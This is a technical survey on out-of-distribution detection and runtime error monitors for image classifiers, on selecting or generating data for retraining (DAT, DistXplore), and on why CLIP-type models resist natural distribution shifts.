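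Only some directions in the feature space help detect any given kind of outlier. When the researchers used OOD images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect cannot choose the directions well.

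Larger networks reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, using the largest logit as the detection score gave an FPR95 of 80% for a ResNet-50 and 45% for the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Even with DINOv2's features, the linear classifier trained on both groups had an error of over 5%.

More training data can make some detectors worse. Bayesian methods measure *epistemic* uncertainty, the uncertainty about what the network's weights should be. This uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if there are still objects the network has never seen. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, one such method became worse at detection as the training set grew, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

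Training on outliers helped with most of the new-class test sets but not with MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the photographs in the auxiliary set. It also reduced accuracy under covariate shift, as described in an earlier section.

Similar failures occur in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted about 95% of OOD examples from the SNLI dataset as in-distribution at the usual threshold. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so the model may have answered many of these correctly. BART also accepted 83% to 88% of examples from QNLI, which is stronger evidence of failure because QNLI has a different task.

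These experiments suggest that a detector's success depends on whether features learned for classification happen to separate the outliers. Classifiers can still be useful detectors, since many of the AUROCs in earlier sections were above 0.9.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* instead judges a monitor by whether it rejects every input outside the model's *scope*, which the paper defines as the inputs the model classifies correctly. This avoids having to decide where the training distribution ends. For example, a CIFAR-10 network was 93.7% accurate on ordinary images, and brightening them in three steps reduced its accuracy to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the images become OOD, but each prediction can still be judged right or wrong as long as the object remains recognisable.

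The perfect OOD detector that the researchers simulated falls short of this goal. With OOD images from new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median experiment, all of them on ID images. This figure depends on how common OOD inputs are. If the network misclassifies a share $e$ of ID inputs, the share of all errors that a perfect new-class detector catches is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}$$

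When $e$ is 7% and there are equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, it catches 13%, because most of the errors are then on ID inputs.

Changing the goal also changed which of six monitors looked best across 54 experiments. The researchers suggest fitting a monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly, since the others do not represent safe inputs. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction for camera-based aircraft landing and describes OOD detection as a rough proxy for detecting a model's errors.

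The case for newer detectors is even weaker when the goal is to find errors. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the maximum softmax probability was the best of nine detectors at this on all five pairs of datasets.

Unfamiliar inputs can be worth detecting for reasons other than catching errors. Ahmed and Courville describe an online tool that identifies wildlife and should refer a possible new species to an expert. Its developers could test it on related species left out of training, and would not need to know whether it detects house numbers.

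Others also favour a narrower problem. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the rest. They suggest that OOD detection may be too broad a problem and that researchers should use more specific structure. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes that detectors identify the kind of shift, because standard scores tend not to distinguish damaged images of known classes from images of new ones.

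Even Li and colleagues accept that an extra "anything else" class can work if its training examples represent the outliers that the system will encounter. Specifying the kind of shift supplies the missing $p_{\text{OOD}}$ in their formula. They doubt that developers can often specify it, citing self-driving cars, for which each unfamiliar object may be different.

### Detectors built on large pretrained models

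Many recent detectors use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar representations. CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples from the task by measuring how similar the image's representation is to that of each class name. The MCM detector applies softmax to these similarities and uses the largest probability as its score.

NegLabel adds a large list of words unrelated to the ID classes. If $a(x,t)$ measures the similarity between image $x$ and text $t$, its score is

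$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c) + \sum_{m} a(x,\hat{t}_m)}$$

where $t_c$ are the class names and $\hat{t}_m$ the added words. An image that resembles the added words more than the class names gets a low score. The list thus gives the detector a rough description of what counts as OOD, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

*OODD* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 30.9% on iNaturalist and 44.7% on Places for MCM, and 1.9% and 35.6% for NegLabel. The Places results are hard to interpret because many of its images may show ImageNet objects. If 59.5% of them do, a detector that accepted 95% of those images would have an FPR95 of at least 56.5%. NegLabel, at 35.6%, would have accepted at most about 60% of them, so part of its apparent success may come from rejecting familiar objects. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues,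 2025) nevertheless describes Places and Textures as rigorously filtered to avoid any overlap with ImageNet.

CLIP does worse on outliers that resemble known classes. *COOkeD* found that CLIP was generally stronger on far OOD images, while an ordinary classifier could be strong on near ones. One possible reason is that CLIP represents the whole image at once and loses small differences. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the parts of an object separately, so their method can tell a bucket from a basket by its body. They report that this cut the false positive rate by about 55% on a benchmark of bird species.

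Models trained on images alone can provide better features for detection than CLIP-type models. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), KNN with DINOv2 features had an average FPR95 of 29% on four standard test sets, compared with 54% for a CLIP-type model. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four test sets, perhaps because the network lost features that did not help separate the 1,000 classes.

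Combining signals also improves detection. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a measure based on the network's features to existing scores. On NINCO, this raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.858 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.865 to 0.886 for GEN, a newer score computed from the output probabilities. The paper's near-OOD average also includes SSB-hard, one of the contaminated test sets.

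A test set from September 2026 is much harder. To build it, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*) looked for OOD images in ImageNet's own validation set. They started with 2,597 images that had been assigned no class in an earlier relabelling project. Two trained annotators examined each image, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 962 images did show an ImageNet class, 980 were ambiguous, and the remaining 655 clearly showed something else. One of the 655 is a picture of a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

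With the best of 21 detectors for each of eight classifiers, the FPR95 ranged from 64% for DINOv3 to 80% for a ResNet-50. It was at least 87% for CLIP-type models with detectors such as MCM. No combination of any kind had an FPR95 below 51%.

The images are unusually hard because they had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. They are OOD in the sense that their true class is missing from the list of classes, but they still come from the training distribution because they went through the same collection process as the training images. The training set probably contains similar mistakes. If a network has learned from barbs labelled "electric ray", treating another barb as in-distribution would be consistent with its training data.

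### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

An object usually counts as unknown to a pretrained model if it is outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though the model may have learned about it during pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD in those first trained on ImageNet-21K, with almost no difference in ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-21K contains the classes that ImageNet-OOD treats as unknown.

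*In or Out?* found less evidence that overlap matters. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection on NINCO about as much for classes absent from ImageNet-21K as for classes in it, so general features may explain much of the benefit. The studies used different test sets, and ImageNet-OOD shares both its classes and its source with the pretraining data, so the jump there could have more than one cause.

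A network can also fail to detect OOD data that is familiar from pretraining. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) found that detection depended on the pretraining method and was much worse when the network's features did not separate the familiar OOD classes cleanly from one another. The paper recommends detectors that do not rely on the boundaries between ID classes.

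Whether this overlap makes a test unfair depends on how the detector will be used. A test with species from the pretraining data is realistic for a wildlife tool that will mostly be used on such species, but it would provide little evidence about how well the detector handles a kind of object that did not exist when those data were collected.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the fixed list of classes with a test of what each model recognises. They collected 30,752 images of 553 concepts, including fictional objects and things that have changed over time. A concept counts as OOD for a model if the similarity between the image and the concept's name is below a threshold set for that model. Across 37 image-text models, the share of images recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, and newer models were not consistently better. A low similarity could mean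 that the pretraining data lacked the concept, or that the model had seen it but learned it badly.

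## Selecting and generating data for retraining

To teach a network to classify inputs like those flagged as unfamiliar, developers have to retrain it on new examples. They can usually collect far more inputs than they can label, so they have to choose which ones to label. They can also generate altered copies of labelled images, but must decide which alterations to make.

Developers who select or generate data for retraining need to know whether the new examples should resemble the existing training data. In Berend's experiment, described earlier, retraining worked better with errors that resembled the existing data, but this result did not settle the question.

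### Keeping the original training data

*Test selection* means choosing a small share of unlabelled inputs for people to label. In 2022, Hu and colleagues retrained 71,280 networks to compare selection methods. They used two network designs for each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, IMDb film reviews and newsgroup posts.

The pool mixed in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) examples in eleven ratios, from entirely ID to entirely OOD. The OOD images were copies altered by one of six ordinary transformations, such as rotation or a brightness change, or by one of two adversarial attacks. The OOD texts were reviews from other sources and posts from ten newsgroups absent from the training data.

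The researchers used a selection method to pick 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the pool, then retrained the network for five or ten more epochs. They tested it on ordinary test data and on a test set with the same mix of ID and OOD examples as the pool.

Earlier studies differed on whether to retrain on the new examples alone or add them to the original training data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the methods selected 10% of the pool.

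| OOD share of pool | Ordinary test data, new examples only | Ordinary test data, old and new | Mixed test data, new examples only | Mixed test data, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −27.40 | −0.01 | +29.68 | +25.89 |
| 80% | −14.81 | +0.15 | +19.56 | +19.10 |
| 50% | −8.07 | +0.36 | +7.86 | +10.94 |
| 20% | −3.27 | +0.58 | +0.97 | +3.99 |

Networks retrained on new examples alone lost much of their accuracy on ordinary data. They did better on the mixed test set only when at least 80% of the pool was OOD, and then by less than four points. Keeping the original data avoided nearly all of the loss in ordinary accuracy.

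In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found an exception in networks that classify Android apps as malicious or harmless. These networks improved more with new examples alone in 25 of 28 comparisons, by about one point on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the form of the data explains this. Each app is represented by 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99% of them "no", and a small change in the pattern may change the correct answer. The researchers tested the networks on the rest of the pool, which was half OOD in most of these comparisons, so the test measured only part of what the networks forgot about ordinary apps.

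### Uncertain examples and random samples

Many selection methods pick the inputs about which the network is least certain, on the theory that it has most to learn from them. DeepGini, for example, scores an input by

$$G(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. An image with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.185. One with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.655, so DeepGini would select it first.

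Hu and colleagues compared six methods. DeepGini, entropy selection and MCP use uncertainty. Entropy selection applies a formula similar to DeepGini's, and MCP selects inputs whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. DSA selects inputs that produce internal activity far from that produced by the training data. CES selects a sample meant to represent the whole pool, and the last method selects inputs at random.

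The table shows how often each method led to the highest accuracy on the image datasets, out of 192 comparisons for each ratio. Ties count for both methods.

| OOD share of pool | Random | CES | DSA | MCP | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 47 | 21 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 70% | 64 | 37 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 29 | 22 | 33 | 45 | 40 | 23 |
| 20% | 11 | 5 | 8 | 42 | 66 | 60 |

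When 70% or more of the pool was OOD, random selection came first more often than any other method, but most of its lead came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with an entirely OOD pool, random selection came first 16 times, CES 15 times and DeepGini 14 times.

Selecting images by uncertainty suits a pool that contains only a few OOD images, because these tend to stand out as uncertain and are also the most useful for retraining. If nearly every image is OOD, the network's probabilities are unreliable for the whole pool, so this method can favour a few classes and miss much of the new data.

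The class counts support this explanation. The researchers measured imbalance by the variance in the number of selected examples per class. For example, if a method selects 100 examples from three classes, a split of 30, 30 and 40 has a variance of 22, and a split of 90, 5 and 5 has a variance of 1,606. When the pools contained only OOD data, the average variance was 479 for entropy selection, 430 for DeepGini and 189 for random selection. However, the researchers found no clear evidence that class balance by itself improves retraining.

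### DAT

Hu and colleagues combined the two approaches in *distribution-aware test selection* (DAT). An Outlier Exposure detector first splits the pool into ID and OOD inputs. DAT then selects the most uncertain ID inputs and a representative sample of the OOD inputs.

Suppose a developer can label only 20 images from a pool of 1,000, and the network has three classes. DAT's setting $\delta$, which is 0.5 by default, is both the detector's threshold and the largest share of the labels that can go to ID images.

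1. The detector gives 600 images a score of 0.5 or less, so DAT treats them as ID and the other 400 as OOD.
2. The ID share of the pool, 60%, is above the limit of 50%. DAT therefore assigns ten labels to ID images and ten to OOD images.
3. From the 600 ID images, it takes the ten with the highest DeepGini scores.
4. From the 400 OOD images, it repeatedly draws ten at random and compares the network's predicted classes for them with its predictions for the test set. If the test predictions are 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% trucks, the ideal draw has five, three and two. A draw of eight, one and one differs from this by 3 + 2 + 1, or 6. A draw of five, four and one differs by only 2, so DAT prefers it.
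5. After 1,000 draws, DAT keeps the closest one and adds it to the ten ID images.

In the experiments with altered images, the researchers set $\delta$ to 0.01 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 for CIFAR-10, because they found that lower values worked better. A $\delta$ of 0.01 allows at most 1% of the selected images to be ID, so DAT on MNIST was close to random selection with an adjustment for class balance.

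The abstract reports that DAT was up to five times better than the other methods on altered images, but this figure compares how often each method came first, not how much accuracy it added. On average, DAT came first in 61 of the 192 comparisons at each ratio, MCP in 26 and DSA in 12. The paper describes random selection as the worst method, but its counts for the separate datasets give random selection about 22 first places. On CIFAR-10, DAT barely led, averaging 14.7 first places out of 64, compared with 14.1 for entropy selection.

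A version of DAT without the detector, which used only the class-matching step for the whole pool, averaged 49 first places, compared with 61 for the full method. This supports the paper's claim that separating ID from OOD data helps, but it also suggests that most of DAT's advantage came from matching the classes.

For natural shifts, the paper gives differences in accuracy. The pools in these tests were entirely OOD.

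| Data | DAT's lead over random | DAT's lead over DeepGini | DAT's lead over the weakest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera traps | 1.61 points | 8.60 points | 9.25 points (entropy) |
| Film and customer reviews | 1.07 points | 0.55 points | 2.66 points (CES) |
| Posts from new newsgroups | 4.75 points | 11.12 points | 30.10 points (CES) |

The abstract's largest claimed gain, 30.09%, corresponds to the last figure, so it is a lead over an unusually weak competitor. The newsgroup test was also unusual because the two networks classified only 0.4% and 6.9% of the new posts correctly before retraining, which suggests that they had to learn ten new classes. Retraining on a sample that missed some of those classes would work poorly.

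DAT also used information that the other methods did not. Its detector was trained on images with the same eight kinds of alteration as the pool. For the wildlife photographs, it was trained on 20,000 other photographs from the new cameras. These examples needed no class labels, but someone had to know that they came from a new source. DAT also used the network's predictions for the unlabelled test set.

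### A comparison of 15 selection methods

Zhang and colleagues included DAT in a larger comparison of 15 methods, covering 1,640 combinations of method, budget and experimental setting. They selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs from each pool and measured the change in accuracy on the rest of the pool. Each pool was either ordinary test data or shifted test data that was half ID and half OOD.

Over the 22 classification settings, k-multisection coverage gave the largest average gain, at 4.37 points. Geometric diversity, which favours sets of images with varied features, gave 4.31, random selection roughly 4.2, and DAT 4.01. The summary table lists 4.04 for random selection because that average also includes settings in which a network predicts a steering angle, where DAT does not apply.

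DAT did slightly worse on average than choosing inputs at random, and even the best method was only about 0.1 or 0.2 points better than random. Almost all of the difference between DAT and random selection came from adversarially altered MNIST digits.

| Data | Accuracy before retraining | Random | DAT | K-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with different class frequencies | 98.97% | +0.78 | +0.80 | +0.72 |
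| Film reviews, no shift (transformer network) | 87.57% | −0.95 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| Film reviews mixed with customer reviews | 78.90% | −0.67 | −0.92 | +0.39 |
| Film reviews, corrupted text | 74.99% | +6.14 | +6.00 | +6.59 |
| Android apps from another collection | 84.48% | +8.81 | +9.27 | +9.75 |
| Android apps, adversarial | 57.28% | +5.45 | +6.21 | +6.51 |
| Film reviews, adversarial | 42.89% | +7.49 | +9.07 | +8.72 |
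| MNIST, adversarial | 50.06% | +38.34 | +34.48 | +37.42 |

Gains were small or negative when the new data resembled the training data, probably because the network had little left to learn from a few more examples. They were much larger on the adversarial digits, which account for about 39% of DAT's average gain. But low accuracy before retraining did not guarantee a large gain. The film-review network started with even lower accuracy on adversarial examples and gained less than ten points.

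These results do not directly contradict those of Hu and colleagues. Their strongest case for DAT was a pool with more than 70% OOD data, while the later study never went above 50% and used smaller budgets. A method can also rank first often, by small margins, and still have an ordinary average.

Together, the two studies suggest that a developer should try random selection before more elaborate methods. Random selection took a fraction of a second in the 2026 tests, while DAT took about six minutes per dataset and k-multisection coverage took about an hour. PACE, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, groups similar inputs and picks representatives from each group. It took 39 seconds and gained 4.15 points in classification, no more than random selection gained.

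The budget also affected the ranking. A method that selects inputs with widely spread features rose from last place to first as the budget grew from 50 to 200, and its average gain rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points. In another test, on film reviews with budgets of 500 to 1,000, geometric diversity gained 4.9 points, random selection 4.5 and DAT 3.9. K-multisection coverage, the best method with small budgets, lowered accuracy by 0.18 points.

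The methods that found the most errors were not the best for retraining. With an average budget of 125 inputs, DSA selected 105 that the network had misclassified, far more than any other method. But retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average.

In the worst case, the pool included Android apps from 2019, and accuracy fell by 27.9 points. DSA selected only apps that the network had misclassified, and the network was retrained on those apps alone. Because there were only two classes, reversing the network's original answer was correct for every app in the retraining set, and the network may have learned to do the same for other apps.

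### The case for training on valid OOD inputs

Test selection needs new inputs, which developers may not have before release. Wang and colleagues instead generate them with a tool called DistXplore. They argue that both training data and tests should include valid OOD inputs, such as digits in unfamiliar styles, which generators that keep only ID images exclude.

The argument is strongest for covariate shift, where the correct label stays the same. The human judgments of generated digits described earlier support the argument's premise, but they do not show whether generated OOD images resemble the unfamiliar inputs that a system will receive.

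DistXplore compares whole sets of images, using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For two sets $X$ and $Y$ with $m$ and $n$ members, the formula in the paper is

$$\text{MMD}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)$$

where $k$ measures how similar two members are. (Many other papers call this quantity the squared MMD.) The first and last terms are the average similarity within each set, and the middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is zero if the sets are identical and grows as they move apart.

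Suppose each image is a single number, and the similarity of two images is $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, which is 1 when the numbers are equal. Let $X$ be {0, 1} and $Y$ be {3, 4}. The average similarity within each set is 0.803, counting each number's similarity to itself. The average between the sets is 0.039. The MMD is therefore 0.803 − 0.079 + 0.803, or about 1.53. If $Y$ moves to {1, 2}, the average between the sets rises to 0.587 and the MMD falls to 0.43.

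DistXplore starts with 100 training images of one class, such as the digit 4, and chooses another class as the target, such as 9. It then uses a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate sets of images, favouring those with the smallest MMD from the training images of 9s. The MMD is computed from the network's logits for each image. Most alterations are transformations such as rotating, shifting or changing the brightness of an image, with limits meant to keep the 4s recognisable.

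After 30 rounds, the network's outputs for the altered 4s resemble its outputs for real 9s. These errors are hard to detect. One defence, which checks how easily an attack can change the network's answer, detected between 24% and 68% of them across ten networks, but at least 72% of the errors from each of three standard adversarial attacks.

For retraining, Wang and colleagues also use sets from earlier rounds, because the hardest errors cover only one kind of difference from the training data. They divide the range of MMD values into $k$ intervals and define the diversity of the sets generated from class $c$ as

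$$\text{Div}(c) = \frac{\sum_{c' \neq c} I(c,c')}{(K-1)\,k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $I(c,c')$ is the number of intervals that the sets from class $c$ reach toward target class $c'$. For example, with ten classes and ten intervals, sets of 4s that reach six intervals for each of the other nine digits have a diversity of 54/90, or 0.6. The measure resembles k-multisection coverage, but it is based on distances between distributions rather than the activity of single neurons.

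### What the robustness gain measures

Wang and colleagues tested DistXplore on ten networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, and compared it with 14 other attacks and test generators. They retrained each network with the same number of images from each tool. Retraining with DistXplore's images gave the highest accuracy for all ten networks, an average of 5.2 percentage points above the best competing tool for each.

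This comparison measures accuracy on 36,000 generated images, all of which the original network misclassified, rather than on ordinary photographs. A quarter of the images come from DistXplore, and the rest come from adversarial attacks, coverage-guided testing with DeepHunter, and tools that take account of the training distribution. All the test images come from new seed images, so none is an altered copy of a seed used for retraining.

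The table shows the results by group for one CIFAR-10 network. LSA searches for images that produce network activity unlike that produced by the training data, and BIM is an adversarial attack.

| Tool used for retraining | DistXplore's errors | Adversarial attacks | Coverage-guided | Distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 59% | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| DeepHunter (k-multisection) | 36% | 66% | 37% | 73% |
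| LSA | 47% | 55% | 28% | 80% |
| BIM | 7% | 95% | 9% | 53% |

Networks tended to do best on errors like those in their retraining data. Retraining on BIM's images, for example, raised accuracy to 95% on adversarial attacks but to only 9% on coverage-guided errors, which include rotated and shifted images. Including DistXplore's own errors in the test therefore gives DistXplore an advantage.

This advantage explains only part of the result. If the four groups count equally, DistXplore averages 64% accuracy and DeepHunter, the next best, averages 53%. Without DistXplore's own errors, the averages are 65% and 59%, so the lead shrinks from about eleven points to seven. The paper's summary table gives DistXplore 83% on this network, which matches the last column and not the average of all four, so the overall gain of 5.2 points may not be exact.

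In a further experiment, covering every target class in the retraining sets mattered more than covering many intervals of MMD. Average accuracy over the ten networks was 79% with the full method, 74% when the sets covered every class but only one interval for each, and 65% when they covered many intervals but only one class. Similarly, DAT's class-matching step accounted for most of its success, although the two experiments measured different things.

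The results are weaker evidence that being OOD is what makes images better for retraining. The tools that stayed close to the training distribution mostly added small amounts of noise, while DistXplore and DeepHunter also moved and rotated the image. Networks retrained with the first group of tools might have done badly on the test because they had not been trained on rotated images, whether or not rotation makes an image OOD. A fairer test would give every tool the same alterations and vary only how far the images could differ from the training data.

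The test also includes no natural shift, such as photographs from a new camera, so the gain of 5.2 points measures robustness only to the mistakes that this group of tools can generate. The paper doesn't report accuracy on ordinary images after retraining.

### Searching where the training data are dense

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, argue that developers waste effort fixing errors that rarely occur in use. Their competing tool therefore looks for failures where the training data are most concentrated.

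The HDA method works at two levels, features and pixels. It uses the encoder of a VAE to estimate how common each image's features are, then chooses as seeds the images that have common features and that the network seems likely to misclassify after a small change. A genetic algorithm searches for a small change to each seed's pixels that causes an error but is hard for a person to notice.

Huang and colleagues define overall robustness as a weighted average,

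$$R = \sum_{\eta} p(\eta)\, R(\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small region around an image, $p(\eta)$ is the probability of that region under the training distribution, and $R(\eta)$ is the share of inputs in it that the network classifies correctly.

DistXplore's test set uses no such weights, so an error near a common kind of image counts as much as one near a rare kind. After retraining with HDA's images, the CIFAR-10 network in the table above was 60% accurate on adversarial attacks but only 4% accurate on DistXplore's errors. HDA's images therefore did not prepare the network for DistXplore's alterations, but the 4% is a poor measure of the weighted robustness that HDA is meant to improve.

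The better choice depends on the inputs the system will receive. Suppose 90% of inputs are common ones, which the network classifies with 95% accuracy, and 10% are rare ones, which it classifies with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%. Raising accuracy on the common inputs to 99% would increase this to 93.1%, while raising accuracy on the rare ones to 70% would increase it to 92.5%. If the rare inputs later make up half of the total, overall accuracy would be 69.5% with the first improvement and 82.5% with the second.

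## Why image-text models such as CLIP withstand some shifts better

DistXplore made networks more robust to images generated by testing tools, but such gains may not carry over to new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks and found that few robustness techniques helped when the test photographs came from a new source. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. A year later CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, lost much less accuracy under such shifts. Its gains could come from the variety of its training images or from their resemblance to the test images.

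### Effective robustness

A more accurate network usually does better on shifted images too, so accuracy under a shift is a poor measure of robustness by itself. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one network's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

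*Effective robustness* is a network's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that its ordinary test score predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ord}}(f))$$

The prediction $\beta$ comes from a set of standard networks. The researchers convert each accuracy $x$ to its *logit*, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and fit a straight line:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

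Suppose the fit gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 75% has a logit of 1.10, so its predicted logit on the shifted images is 0.50, or an accuracy of 62.2%. If it classifies 70% of the shifted images correctly, its effective robustness is 7.8 points. A second network with an ordinary accuracy of 85% has a predicted accuracy of 75.7%. If it classifies 76% of the shifted images correctly, its effective robustness is only 0.3 points, although it makes fewer mistakes on them than the first network.

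A technique can raise effective robustness just by making a network worse on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much the technique changes accuracy under the shift. In one video test, a network had to label a frame and its neighbours correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but for ResNet-50s the average relative robustness was −8.5 points.

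### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues call a shift *synthetic* if it comes from editing existing images, for instance by adding noise, and *natural* if the test images are unedited. Their 204 networks included 78 with standard ImageNet training, 86 with a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 that had learned from much more data. They tested these under 213 conditions. Five natural test sets are common in this research:

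- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection process of the original ImageNet test set.
- ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against random backgrounds.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

For standard networks, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Robustness to synthetic changes predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 poorly, with a correlation of 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

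More data helped in several cases, but not all. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. For two networks that used the same Google collection of 300 million images, it was 1.1 and −0.2 points. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, where extra data added as much as 29.1 points. Some techniques without extra data also helped there, and combining two kinds of data augmentation added 11.2 points.

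One experiment tried to separate size from variety by training networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to 1/32. Accuracy fell as the number of images decreased, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. This suggests that more images of the same kind make a network more accurate without increasing its effective robustness. The experiment covered only training sets smaller than ImageNet, so size might matter differently for very large ones.

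### CLIP's gains

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs *zero-shot*, without training on ImageNet's labels, by matching them to phrases such as "a photo of a banana". Across seven natural distribution shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted data by up to 75%.

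OpenAI's researchers then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2. Since ImageNetV2 closely copies ImageNet's collection process, the classifier seems to have learned patterns specific to that process. However, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models remained significantly more robust than standard ones after further training on ImageNet, though less so than before.

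*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did not improve on standard models except under natural shifts.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and any of them could have caused the gains. It was trained on far more images, from different sources. It learned from captions instead of class labels, and it used written prompts at test time. Its training objective was also *contrastive*, which means it rewarded the network for representing an image more similarly to its own caption than to the captions of other images.

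### Changing one factor at a time

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels.

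The classifier scored 48.7% on ImageNet, while CLIP scored 31.5%. A fairer comparison uses classifiers trained on fewer of the images, because their ImageNet accuracy is closer to CLIP's.

| Model | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
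| Classifier | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

CLIP did slightly better than both classifiers on ObjectNet and worse than both on sketches, so captions gave it no general advantage. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy to as much as 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness.

The second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 14.8 million Flickr images with text, on which CLIP does show improved robustness. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then trained it to classify the roughly 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The network's accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. A network without a language model can therefore be about as robust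 as CLIP if it learns from the same images.

The other possible causes did not explain the gains either. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive methods that used only ImageNet's images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet to rule out the number of training images as a cause.

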